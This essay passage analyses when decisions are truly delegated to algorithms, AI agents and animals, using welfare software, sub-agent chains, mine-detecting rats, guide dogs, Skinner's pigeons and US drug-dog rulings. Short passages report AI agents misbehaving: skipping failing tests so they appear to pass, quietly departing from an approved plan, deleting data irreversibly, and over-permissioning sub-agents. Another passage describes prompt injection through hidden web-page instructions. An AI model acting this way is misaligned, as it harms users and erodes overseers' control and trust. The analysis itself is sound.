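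Arkansas, by contrast, did delegate decisions about home care, mostly, it seems, to the people who wrote an algorithm. Calo and Citron report that in 2016 the state's human services department stopped sending nurses to assess how much care disabled people needed and used the algorithm instead. It cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, so they cannot have settled how much care should follow from each person's condition. A hundred nurses would not all have agreed on how much the amputee needed, either.

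### Early steps and final decisions

Officials often insist that software only prepares a decision and a person makes it. benjosaur, who builds software in government and has to ensure that decision-making "is not delegated" to AI, doubts that it is so simple. When a government consults the public on a new law, software can label the replies by theme. Readers can reasonably disagree about which themes are most important, and any set of labels loses information. The labels shape the account that ministers receive, and so which responses seem reasonable to them. McCann has the same concern about software that summarizes an application before an official reads it, because summarizing involves policy choices that people often make only implicitly.

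This objection is largely right, since the minister still decides whether to change the law. But choosing which themes reach her is a separate decision, which civil servants used to make by reading the replies and the labelling software now makes. Although the minister keeps the last word and can reject advice she disagrees with, she can't reject an omission she doesn't know about. Counting this as delegation stretches the third condition a little, because choosing themes doesn't directly change what anyone may do.

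It is hard to show that automation has changed the outcome in a particular case because, as benjosaur notes, two teams of civil servants might reach different conclusions from the same replies. A change in the whole spread of outcomes once software does the labelling would be better evidence.

Software can also influence a choice while showing every option. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which people had to choose a friendly unit to attack the most dangerous enemy one. Some people saw a plain list of possible pairings, with distances and other facts. Others saw all the pairings in order of priority, only the top three, or only the best one. The recommendations were right 80% of the time in some trials and 60% in others. When they were wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, including the full ranking,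 but not with the plain list. The section on sign-off discusses whether somebody who always approves the top option has decided anything.

### Driving a car and governing a country

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about which decisions people should ever hand to AI. The dispute began with Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Castro (2026) wrote in a Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

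Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

Amodei would not hand governing to AI, but he distinguished it from particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which appears to reprint Axios's story, gives his examples as "driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He thought giving AI more agency in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives.

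The tasks on Amodei's list can be delegations too. A passenger who could have driven herself lets the car decide when to brake and when to overtake. As long as she can stop it or take the wheel, all four conditions hold. So Amodei's distinction concerns which powers people should hand over, not the difference between delegating and using a tool.

Handing government to AI might not be delegation. A company can't give away the power to govern a country, because it doesn't hold that power. If people gave that power to a system far more intelligent than themselves, they might be unable to take it back, and then they would have abdicated, like the king in the first section. So part of what Amodei opposes may be less of a delegation than what he favours.

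It is also hard to separate governing from completing tasks, because much of government consists of tasks, such as working out who owes a welfare debt or who may have a visa. Amodei lists writing software as a task, yet Colorado's programmers made benefits policy by doing it. If a state asked an AI to turn its welfare statutes into a working system, the AI would have to settle whatever the statutes left vague. It would have made many decisions in writing the program, even if the finished program only applied complete rules and decided nothing itself.

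## Who can delegate what to whom: humans, computers and animals compared

Computers can both delegate decisions and receive them, whereas animals only receive them. For example, an AI given the job of turning welfare statutes into software might pass some of the coding to other programs and ask an official to rule on a vague clause.

No published typology of delegation seems to cover humans, computers and animals together. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from human to AI, from AI to AI, and from AI to human. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, include animals, but they ask which member of a team should do which job. At an airport, for example, a dog is better than a person at smelling a suitcase, and a person is better at looking through it. Comparing their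 abilities does not tell us who may decide whether the suitcase can go on the plane. The taxonomy in *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* is meant to separate the automated decisions that are ethically permissible from those that are not.

The table below combines the first two schemes and applies the four conditions for delegation to each pairing.

| Giver | To a human | To a computer | To an animal |
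|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A judge lets a probation officer set curfew hours | A bank lets a credit model settle which applicants it refuses | A demining team treats ground as safe if a trained rat gives no signal |
| Computer | An AI agent hires an organiser and lets her choose the caterer; dispatch software that assigns drivers is a doubtful case | An AI agent splits a job among sub-agents | No clear case; a collar that steers cattle controls them and hands nothing over |
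| Animal | Empty, because animals hold no authority to confer | Empty, for the same reason | Empty, for the same reason |

### Animals as delegates

A rat that searches for landmines scratches the ground where it smells explosives because trainers have rewarded it for doing so. It does not know that it has any power. Its scratch matters because people have agreed to act on it, and they could stop doing so at any time.

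Handlers of sniffer dogs have "radically different conceptions" of the dogs' agency, according to *(In)tangible Teamwork*, an article about such teams. We can say whether a handler has delegated anything to a dog without settling that dispute. One handler may regard the dog as a colleague and another as a tool, but if both open every suitcase at which the dog sits down, both have given it the same power.

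*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) recommends working animals as a starting point for thinking about trust in AI systems. Soldiers have trusted animals in war, even though well-trained, reliable animals that are close to their handlers can still act unpredictably or against the handlers' wishes.

People have also relied on animals without knowing how they work. Early researchers assumed that mine dogs found buried objects by smell, but *In Dogs We Trust?*, an article on these dogs, describes how hard this was to prove. The researchers put strong odours such as aniseed into test wells, expecting the dogs to do worse. Only some did, and the same dog could respond differently to the same chemical on different occasions. The researchers then hid lumps of breezeblock in wells built from identical blocks. This should have defeated any animal that relied on smell, but all the dogs did well. The scientist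 Zuckerman was reluctant to give up the smell theory, and its defenders suggested that the artificial wells had introduced some unknown factor.

A delegator can hand over a question without knowing how the delegate will answer it. Setting sensible limits is harder, though, because nobody can predict from first principles when such a delegate will fail.

### Why animals give nothing

Moor distinguishes ability from power. A guide dog has the ability to judge whether a kerb is safe, perhaps better than its owner can. But it has no recognised power to decide for her until people give it that power, and it cannot pass the power to another dog.

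A cow that the rest of the herd follows is a harder case, because she has something like de facto authority. But nothing suggests that she ever leaves a question for another cow to settle, sets limits on the answer, and later takes the question back. When a guide dog stops and its owner works out what to do, the dog has not delegated the decision to her. She already had the power to make it, and by Iuliano's definition nobody can delegate a power to someone who already holds it.

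Computers can direct animals. Cohen and colleagues mention research in which animals learned to respond to computer-sent signals, such as shocks, when they strayed outside safe limits. Some cattle now wear collars that work similarly. The farmer draws a boundary on a map, and the collar makes a sound when a cow approaches the boundary and shocks her if she keeps going. The cow can still choose which grass to eat, as she could inside a wooden fence, but in neither case has she been delegated a decision to make for someone else.

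A computer could conceivably delegate to an animal. Suppose an airport's system uses a conveyor belt to send suspicious suitcases past a dog, and releases every suitcase that gets no reaction. The dog's response would determine what happens to each one. But if the airport's managers had set up this procedure, they would be the ones delegating, and the computer would only be carrying it out. The computer would more plausibly be delegating if it could choose for itself whether to consult a dog, a scanner or a human inspector.

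### Dispatch software and hired people

Asking who chose to give this question to this delegate also helps with computers that direct people. When ride-hailing software sends a driver to a passenger, it decides which driver gets the fare. The company delegated that decision to the software. The driver receives mostly an errand, such as picking up a passenger and taking her to the airport.

Tomašev and colleagues instead write that such systems allocate tasks, set performance measures and enforce norms of behaviour, "effectively delegating managerial functions" to human workers. This seems largely the wrong way round, because the software has taken those functions over from managers. Drivers still make some decisions, such as whether a drunk passenger is fit to travel, but that discretion usually comes from the company's terms or the law. The paper also cites a growing literature that links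 these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs, which seems inconsistent with workers having taken on a manager's role.

An AI agent that hires people can be a clearer case. Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange a conference for at most $20,000. The agent hires a local organiser, gives her $5,000 for food, and lets her pick the caterer. This meets all four conditions: the agent has the power to spend, the choice of caterer is open, the organiser's choice commits the money, and the agent can lower her budget or end the contract.

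Tomašev and colleagues expect much more of this. They propose markets where agents advertise tasks, and people or other programs bid for them. An agent would have to decide which parts of a job need human judgement, given that people are slower and usually cost more. The contracts would protect the worker as well as the agent, for instance by guaranteeing her payment if the agent cancelled.

### Whether a computer only passes on a person's power

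The conference agent got its spending power from the company. Every power that a computer holds in these examples came from a person or an institution, so we might say that computers can only sub-delegate.

This is right about where the power comes from, but the word "only" is misleading. A probation officer's power comes from a judge, whose own power comes from a constitution, and a minister's usually comes from Parliament. Most human givers also get their power from someone else, and nobody concludes that they can't delegate. The agent also did what givers do, since it chose the organiser, whom the company may never have heard of, and set her budget.

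The agent still differs from a minister, because the British and Australian statutes on automated decisions give a computer no authority in its own right. They either leave an official responsible for the computer or treat its decision as the minister's own. So it seems best to call the agent the immediate giver of the power and the company its source. If the organiser picks a caterer that poisons the delegates, we need to know both who chose the organiser and who let an agent choose her.

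Horowitz and colleagues concede that automation in surgery and defence may not be true delegation, because training requirements and clear procedures establish in advance who is responsible. But a judge's order also establishes responsibility in advance, and the probation officer still has to decide when the curfew starts.

Under the old rule against sub-delegation, a delegate may pass on a power only if the person who first gave it allowed this. A user who asks an agent for a website may expect it to use other programs, forbid it to, or have no idea that it could. In the last case, it's doubtful that she has allowed it to. Greene's principle that people should decide which decisions machines will make is hard to satisfy when the user doesn't know how many machines are involved.

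In a security problem known as the confused deputy, an attacker tricks a program that holds valid credentials into using them on the attacker's behalf, perhaps by hiding instructions in a web page that the program reads. This resembles delegation because the program does what the attacker wants, but it fails the first condition and so isn't delegation, because the attacker had no power to give the program.

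### Sub-agents and their failures

Computers assigned work to one another long before language models. In the 1980 Contract Net Protocol, one program announces a task, others bid according to what they can do, and the first program chooses one of the bidders. In a recent system called the Virtual Lab, an AI acting as principal investigator directs discussions among AI "scientists". According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a human researcher sets the Virtual Lab's objective and can redirect the work.

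Whether a sub-agent decides anything depends on its instructions, as it does for a person. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution", where an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, where the agent may break up the objective and pursue goals of its own along the way. Atomic execution is usually an errand under the four conditions. At the other extreme, an agent can delegate delegation itself by asking another agent to find and assign sub-tasks.

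Long chains of delegation also carry the risk that nobody questions a bad instruction. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents have a wide one, since they tend to comply unless a request breaks a definite rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to save money by removing unused servers. The agent has one sub-agent list the servers with no traffic in the past month and another delete everything on the list. One of the servers holds the annual accounts, which nobody opens until April. The agents delete the accounts because each does what it was asked without checking what the user meant by "unused".

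They propose building agents that notice when a request is ambiguous in context and stop to ask about it. This would help, but users also complain about agents that ask too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. This left 6,623 reports of failure. In 276 of these, an agent had done something consequential or hard to reverse without asking, and in another 81 it had asked for permission when it should have proceeded.

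Only 42 reports, or 0.6%, concerned what the paper calls unsanctioned delegation, such as starting unnecessary sub-agents or giving them too many permissions. These reports show that unsanctioned delegation happens, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people post about what they notice and find annoying. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the number of Reddit reports about a kind of failure did not predict how common it was among them. The users also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. For example, someone who sees only a finished website may never learn that a sub-agent had access to her email while building it.

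One safeguard, which computer scientists call privilege attenuation, is for each agent to pass on less power than it has. An agent that can read and edit a whole database should give a sub-agent access only to the rows it needs, and perhaps permission only to read them. This limits the damage if somebody compromises the sub-agent. Privilege attenuation is stricter than the rule that nobody can give away a power they lack, because that rule still lets an agent pass on all the power it has.

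The first delegator in a chain may also struggle to monitor the last delegate. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, then A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A would then judge B partly by how well B checks others. This works only if A has good reason to trust B's checking, so they add that an outside body should certify it.

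### What the giver hands over

How much power is delegated depends on more than who delegates to whom. Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to each action, so one party may be allowed to propose a step, another to approve it and a third to stop it. The next table extends this idea to animals.

| What the giver hands over | What the delegate's response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Permits or starts an action that someone else carries out | A rat scratches, and a deminer digs |
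| Clearance by silence | Ends the search if no signal comes | A rat crosses a strip of land without scratching, and people walk on it |
| Veto | Blocks an action that someone else has chosen | A guide dog refuses to step into traffic |
| Recommendation | Proposes an answer that has no effect until someone adopts it | A program advises a scientist to drop a hypothesis |
| Default | Takes effect unless someone objects in time | A coding agent carries out its plan after ten minutes if the user doesn't stop it |
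| Final choice | Takes effect with no further step | Three pigeons steer a missile towards one of two ships |
| Choice of the rule | Fixes how others will settle later cases | A program writes a university's admissions criteria |

The same delegate can hold several of these powers. A mine-detection rat has the first two, and people often fail to notice the second.

### Triggers and silence

Trigger power depends on a prior understanding of what an alert allows. The best-known example is the drug dog whose alert lets police search a car. An animal can be informative without having this power. The psychologist B. F. Skinner retells a story that, in the First World War, British submarines released food in the English Channel to teach gulls to follow submarines, so that watchers on shore could look for flocks. The gulls followed German and British submarines alike, and the watchers learned only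 where to look. In that account the gulls were tools, because their gathering did not make any action permissible.

When a rat scratches the ground, a demining team usually has to treat the spot as a possible mine. Poling, Beyene and colleagues (2011), in *Using trained Pouched Rats to detect land mines*, report that giant African pouched rats searched 93,400 square metres in Mozambique in 2009 and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. The rats gave 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres, or about 308 in total, roughly three for each find. Each false alarm meant that somebody investigated harmless soil, which took time but was tolerable.

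The rats gave no signal over almost all of that land, and a missed mine is more dangerous than a false alarm. If people rely on the rat alone, they may discover a missed mine only when somebody steps on it. A rat that has lost interest in the task is also as quiet as one that has searched carefully and found nothing. In Mozambique, people checked the ground with metal detectors and found no further mines. This is good evidence for the rats, but it also means that people there did not rely on the rats' silence alone.

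Sometimes the rats check a machine's work. *Giant African pouched rats (Cricetomys gambianus) that work on tilled soil* (Edwards, Cox and colleagues, 2015) describes their use for quality control on 28,050 square metres that a mechanical tiller had already worked over. The rats found 58 mines and fragments that a team relying on the tiller alone would have left in the ground.

Not everybody would agree that the animals decide anything. Dogs have supported demining in many countries for about three decades, according to the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the use of MDD* (2023). But *HMA Global SOPs 2018* (2018), a set of demining procedures, holds that search and clearance is "always 'manual demining'", even when dogs or machines assist. Nobody can be fully confident that land is safe unless reliable staff have carried out or overseen every stage. These staff choose where to search,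 make sure the search is done properly, and remove what is found.

This is sound advice, and on such a site the dog's power is limited. But a supervisor can see only that the dog covered every strip, not smell what it smelled. If the dog gives no alert and nobody searches the ground again by other means, the dog has decided that there was nothing to find, while the supervisor has decided only that the search was complete.

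### The guide dog's veto

Guide dogs normally do as their owners ask, but trainers also teach them "intelligent disobedience", which means refusing a dangerous command, such as an order to go forward when a car is coming. The owner decides where to go and when to set off, and the dog can only refuse.

The dog's veto is usually temporary. Cohen and colleagues describe the normal routine, in which the dog stops and the owner investigates. If she finds a wall or a stair, perhaps, she can go round it or climb it. She can also let go of the harness and walk on, which would be unwise if the obstacle is a car, so she keeps the power to decide.

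The dog cannot explain a refusal, so its owner must either trust it or investigate the cause herself, which can be risky. Cohen and colleagues suggest adding a camera and software that would tell her what the obstacle is. This would also change the dog's power, because if she knew it had stopped for a puddle, she could treat the stop as advice and walk through.

The trainers taught the guide dog when to refuse, but its handler gives it the authority to do so. The power to decide whether she crosses a road was hers, and she delegates part of it each time she picks up the harness. She may also have to correct the dog. Some guide dogs become prone to pulling, and their handlers learn to expect and counter it.

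AI systems often include a critic that has no veto. Zheng and colleagues point out that labels such as "planner" and "critic" may not specify which program can decide what, so a program acting as critic may find a serious flaw in an experiment and be unable to stop it. The critic has a power like a guide dog's refusal only if the system's designers also make the other programs wait for its judgment.

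### Recommendations and defaults

The table includes recommendations because, although they are only advice, they can easily become more than that. Zheng and colleagues distinguish formal authority from effective influence. For example, software that labels replies to a public consultation has no right to approve a law but can influence its content.

An agent can also exceed its role. One user whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase wanted an agent to advise on a document, but it started rewriting sections. Another approved a plan and then found that the agent "quietly does something else". In both cases the user had kept the final choice, and the agent exceeded its delegation by acting as though that choice were its own.

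A user has the same right to refuse a default as a recommendation, but only the default takes effect if nobody does anything. If a coding agent recommends deleting a file and the user goes to lunch, the file is still there when she comes back. If the agent will delete it in ten minutes unless she objects, the file is gone. A veto, by contrast, stops something from happening.

### Pigeons in a missile

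During the Second World War, Skinner trained pigeons to steer a missile. A lens in the missile's nose projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate, and the bird pecked at the image, hoping for grain. Skinner explains in *Pigeons in a Pelican* that four air valves at the edges of the plate registered the pecks. The valves let in equal amounts of air when the target was in the centre. When the image moved even a quarter of an inch to one side, the amounts became unequal, and the difference corrected the missile's course.

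Some of this was not delegation. One pigeon kept a simulated missile aimed at a particular street intersection on an aerial map for five minutes. A hundred people given the same job would all aim at the same intersection, so the bird had nothing to decide and was part of the steering mechanism.

But Skinner also planned to train birds on whole classes of target, such as ships at sea. A missile falling towards two ships could hit either, and nobody would have told the birds which to choose. To guard against lapses, the design put three pigeons in the missile's nose, each with its own lens and plate, and combined their pecks into one signal. Skinner admits "there is no guarantee" that all three would pick the same ship. But with only two ships in view, at least two birds had to agree, and the apparatus could punish the third until it joined them. Skinner therefore set the majority rule but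 left the choice of ship to the pigeons.

This is a final choice in the strongest sense, since nobody had to approve it and it could not be undone. The fourth condition is in some doubt, because a commander could hardly take back power from three pigeons in a falling missile. He could still have set limits beforehand by choosing the birds, the target class and the release point, much as a patient writes limits into a healthcare proxy. Pigeons never steered a missile in combat. Skinner thought the main difficulty was persuading a committee of physical scientists that anyone could adequately control a pigeon's behaviour.

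### Choosing the rule

Whoever chooses a rule can settle thousands of cases without seeing any of them. If a program writes a university's admissions criteria and clerks apply them exactly, the clerks decide nothing. Letting a program choose the rule therefore delegates more than letting it make any single final decision, though it can look like less because the program never admits or rejects anyone.

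Programs also take this power without being given it. In one complaint that Mittal and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped instead. The tests were the user's rule for what counted as working software, and the agent changed that rule when it had discretion only over how to satisfy it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have usually arranged these powers on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known one, which has ten levels, in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. Those two levels correspond to a recommendation and a default. At the tenth, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

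Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the scale more flexible by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. They also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

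The model fits the pigeons quite well. With two ships in view, they performed three of the four functions, and the machinery performed the fourth by moving the missile's controls. The model fits the rats less well. It accurately describes what happens when a rat scratches: the rat gathers information and, in a sense, analyses it, then people select the action and dig. But when the rat doesn't scratch and people walk on the land, the rat has also settled something, and the model has no obvious place to record this because the rat hasn't selected an action. A guide dog's veto is also hard to place on a scale that runs from doing nothing to doing everything, because the dog can overrule its owner about one step but has no influence over the rest of the journey.

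These schemes also may not describe what people actually do when they operate complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study such work, agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that this leaves a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life. The objection is weaker when levels are used to describe who is allowed to do what, because a bank, for example, can state that its staff have ten minutes to stop a payment, whether or not they ever do.

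### Trust as well as decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by members of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust. Someone hands off trust when she relies on an AI not to do her serious harm, even though it could. For example, a programmer may make every important choice about her software but let an AI write most of the code. If the AI could insert a security hole that she wouldn't notice, she has handed off trust. If she also stops choosing how to structure the program and accepts nearly anything the AI suggests, she has handed off decisions too.

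The draft's test for the second kind is whose mind an outsider should study. In its example, a child king trusts his Grand Vizier to run the country. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should find out what the Vizier thinks. This is a good way to detect a recommendation that has in practice become a final choice. It also works for animals. To predict whether a guide dog and its owner will cross a road, we should ask what the owner wants if the road is empty, and what the dog has learned if a lorry is coming.

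The test has limits. One reader suggested a possible "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings. An outsider who studied only the president's values would predict those decisions badly, but the president might still reject some of the AI's proposals. An AI can have power both by making recommendations and by choosing what to report, and the draft's two categories do not clearly separate these.

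Another reader thought that trust-handoff was too vague to be useful. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but we would not normally say that its shareholders had handed off trust to them. The draft also describes AI systems that monitor one another both as an extreme form of trust-handoff and as a possible way to avoid it. One author accepted the analogy with human society and asked for better terms.

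The objection is fair, because nearly everybody depends on people who could harm them. But it mostly shows that exposure to harm comes in degrees, a point already in the draft, and exposure is still different from delegation. A blind man who walks with a guide dog is exposed to harm, since the dog could pull him off the kerb. He has given it the authority to refuse a crossing, but not to pull him into the road.

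## How a drug dog's alert comes to authorise a search

American courts have defined what a drug dog's alert permits in more detail than anyone has defined what a rat's scratch or a guide dog's refusal permits. When Aldo alerted at Clayton Harris's door handle, Officer Wheetley could search the truck only because judges had ruled, in a series of cases on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, that an alert can justify a search.

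### The Fourth Amendment and probable cause

The Fourth Amendment, which the Congressional Research Service prints in full, protects people, their homes and their belongings against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It allows judges to issue warrants only if there is probable cause. A warrant is written permission to search a particular place or seize particular things.

Police ordinarily need a warrant to conduct a search. *Such Good Boys* (2024), a law review note on dog alerts, explains that an officer who has probable cause may search a car without one. A judge usually considers the evidence before anybody opens a suitcase, but the officer at the roadside decides whether the evidence justifies searching a car. A court usually reviews that decision only if prosecutors charge the driver and he asks the court to exclude what the police found.

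An officer has probable cause when the facts would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court calls this a "fair probability". *Probabilistic Presumptions in Fourth Amendment Decision-Making* (Kahn-Fogel, 2021) recounts that the Court has refused to put a percentage on this standard. The Court tells judges to weigh all the circumstances instead of applying fixed rules.

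### Why a sniff is not a search

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that a drug dog's sniff was not a search. If it were, police would generally need probable cause before they brought out the dog, and the alert would come too late to supply it. Federal agents in New York suspected that Raymond Place, who had just flown in from Miami, was carrying drugs. They took his two suitcases to another airport, where a dog reacted positively to the smaller one and ambiguously to the larger. It was late on a Friday, so the agents kept both until Monday, when a magistrate gave them a warrant for the smaller case and they found 1,125 grams of cocaine in it.

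Justice O'Connor wrote that the sniff was not a search because nobody had to open the luggage and because a sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics". An officer who rummages through a suitcase also sees everything else in it. Place still won his case because the agents had held his luggage for 90 minutes before the sniff, which was too long on mere suspicion. Justice Brennan complained that the Court could have decided the case on that ground without ruling on sniffs.

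The U.S. Supreme Court applied the ruling to a traffic stop in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Caballes for speeding. A second trooper heard about the stop on the radio, drove over, and walked a dog around the car while the first was still writing a warning. The dog alerted at the trunk, which contained marijuana, and Caballes received a 12-year sentence and a fine of $256,136. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the police had no reason to suspect drugs before the dog arrived.

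The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Justice Stevens reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a sniff that reveals only contraband does not invade anyone's privacy. He contrasted the dog with a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house in an earlier case. The camera could have revealed details of lawful activity, such as what time somebody took her nightly bath.

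Justice Souter replied in dissent that the "infallible dog" is "a creature of legal fiction". Dogs make mistakes (the next section covers how many), so an alert can cause police to open a trunk that holds only private belongings. He would have treated the sniff as the first step of a search. He also warned that police could now lead dogs past every car in a parking garage without suspecting anybody. The majority rightly noted that a mistaken alert does not in itself reveal anything private, but the search that follows does, and police use the dog so that they will be allowed to search.

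### Limits on place and time

In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that taking a drug dog onto a home's porch to investigate what is inside is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Police had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. A handler took a dog named Franky to the porch, where he sat down at the base of the front door, as he had been trained to do where an odour was strongest. A detective used this alert to get a warrant, and the police found the plants.

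Five of the nine justices held that the police had already carried out a search by taking Franky onto the porch. Justice Scalia wrote that custom lets any visitor walk up and knock, but not explore the porch with a trained dog hoping to find evidence. Justice Alito pointed out in dissent that Franky and his handler had used the ordinary path and that the visit had taken a minute or two.

Scalia relied on the homeowner's rights over the ground next to the house, but many people have no such ground. The UNC School of Government's *Florida v. Jardines* notes that police may therefore still be able to take a dog to the front door of some apartments. In *The Dog Days Fourth Amendment Jurisprudence*, Kinports (2013) objects that the ruling may give poorer people less protection.

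The limit on how long police can hold a driver for a dog sniff dates from 2015. According to Case Clips' *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), Officer Struble had finished dealing with a driver, Rodriguez, and given him a written warning by 12:28 a.m. Struble then asked to walk his dog around the car. Rodriguez refused, and Struble made him wait for a second officer, who arrived at 12:33. The dog alerted on its second pass around the car, seven or eight minutes after the warning, and the police found a large bag of methamphetamine.

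Justice Ginsburg wrote for a majority of six that police may not prolong a traffic stop for a sniff unless they have a separate reason to suspect a crime. She distinguished looking for drugs from checking a licence or looking for outstanding warrants, which are part of keeping the roads safe. An officer also cannot gain "bonus time" for the dog by writing a ticket quickly. Justice Alito called the decision arbitrary, and it does make the legality of a sniff depend partly on staffing. If a colleague had written the warning while Struble walked the dog, as in Caballes's case, the sniff would not have prolonged the stop and Rodriguez would have had no grounds to object.

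### The two stops of Clayton Harris

Those cases concern when police may use a dog, whereas *Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerns how strongly the dog's alert counts as evidence. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Aldo was a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. Wheetley searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches, but Aldo had not been trained to detect any of them. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked methamphetamine at home.

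While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley pulled him over again, this time for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle. Wheetley searched the truck a second time and found nothing of interest.

Harris asked the trial court to suppress the evidence from the first stop. The state relied mostly on evidence of training. Aldo had taken a 120-hour course with a different handler, and a private company called Drug Beat had certified him for a year. He and Wheetley had then done a 40-hour refresher course together and practised for four hours a week. According to their training logs, Aldo always found the hidden drugs, and he earned "satisfactory", the higher of two possible marks, every day.

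Harris's lawyer did not dispute any of that, but she pointed out that the certificate had expired the year before the first stop, and that neither search had found a drug that Aldo was trained to detect. Wheetley recorded only the alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could work out how often Aldo alerted to cars without drugs in them. Wheetley thought Aldo had alerted to Harris's truck both times because Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the door handle.

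The trial court sided with Wheetley, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. It required the state in every case to produce the dog's training and certification records and explain them, to give evidence of the handler's experience, and to produce the dog's field records, including alerts after which police found nothing. Its judges thought the field records might show that the handler was cueing the dog, or prompting it to alert, perhaps unknowingly, or that the dog was responding to the smell of drugs that were no longer there.

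### What the Supreme Court decided about Aldo

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in February 2013. Justice Kagan first objected to the checklist. A judge deciding whether there was probable cause must consider all the evidence together, so strong evidence on one point can make up for a gap on another. Under Florida's rule, no other evidence could make up for missing field records. She wondered how a dog on its first day of work could pass.

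She also thought field records were poor evidence. If a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, the officer normally lets the car go and never learns of the mistake. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs were well hidden or were gone but had left a smell. In a training exercise, by contrast, the people running the test know where the drugs are.

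The Court therefore held that a court can presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a "bona fide organization" has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. Aldo's training was enough, even though his certificate had expired.

Under this ruling, a defendant can still challenge a trained dog's alert. Kagan refused to make field records compulsory, but wrote that they "may sometimes be relevant", and the defendant can question the handler about them. The defendant can also argue that the training was lax, that the handler cued the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. People often read the ruling too broadly. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes it as making a trained dog's positive reaction "probable cause per se", and some courts have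 treated field records as irrelevant. Harris tried to argue in the Supreme Court that Aldo's training had included too little blind testing, in which neither the dog nor the handler knows where the drugs are. The Court would not consider this because his lawyer had not raised it at trial, so the quality of Aldo's training was never really tested in court.

Some of Kagan's reasoning is open to doubt. She trusted police training partly because only accurate dogs help officers find contraband without wasting their time. But an officer who already suspects a driver may care more about having grounds to search than about the dog's accuracy. Aldo's first alert was very useful to Wheetley although the truck contained none of the five drugs. The explanation about lingering odours was plausible for a man who cooked methamphetamine, but if police can offer it whenever a search finds nothing, no failed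 search can count as evidence that a dog is inaccurate.

### How lower courts have applied the presumption

Kinports predicted in 2013 that *Harris* would work as a bright-line rule, under which a trained dog's alert is always enough to justify a search. A driver who wants to rebut the presumption that the alert gives probable cause needs details of the dog's training, which the police hold.

Kahn-Fogel tested this by reading every federal trial court opinion in the Westlaw database up to May 2020 that cited *Harris* and mentioned a dog. In 141 of the 278 opinions, the parties in a criminal or habeas corpus case disputed whether an alert had provided probable cause. The courts found the alert too unreliable in 12 of those 141, or about 8.5%.

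Nine of the 12 cases involved problems with training, certification or the evidence for them. One judge faulted a certification programme for not using double-blind tests. Another rejected a dog meant to detect concealed people because nobody, including its handler, could explain how it told the smell of a hidden passenger from that of an ordinary one. The other three cases involved problems with the sniff itself. In one of them, a dog named Bosco, who was used to working on cool nights, sniffed a car in the heat and often wasn't paying attention. The handler later changed his account of what Bosco did.

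These cases show that the presumption can be rebutted, so Kinports's prediction was too strong. But the government won the argument about the dog in 129 of 141 cases, and in at least two of the 12 it lost, the court found probable cause for other reasons. Kahn-Fogel also reports that some judges have refused to let defendants see field records the police do have, and thinks this misreads *Harris*, where complete records did not exist. Video from police cameras helps defendants somewhat, because a judge can watch the sniff.

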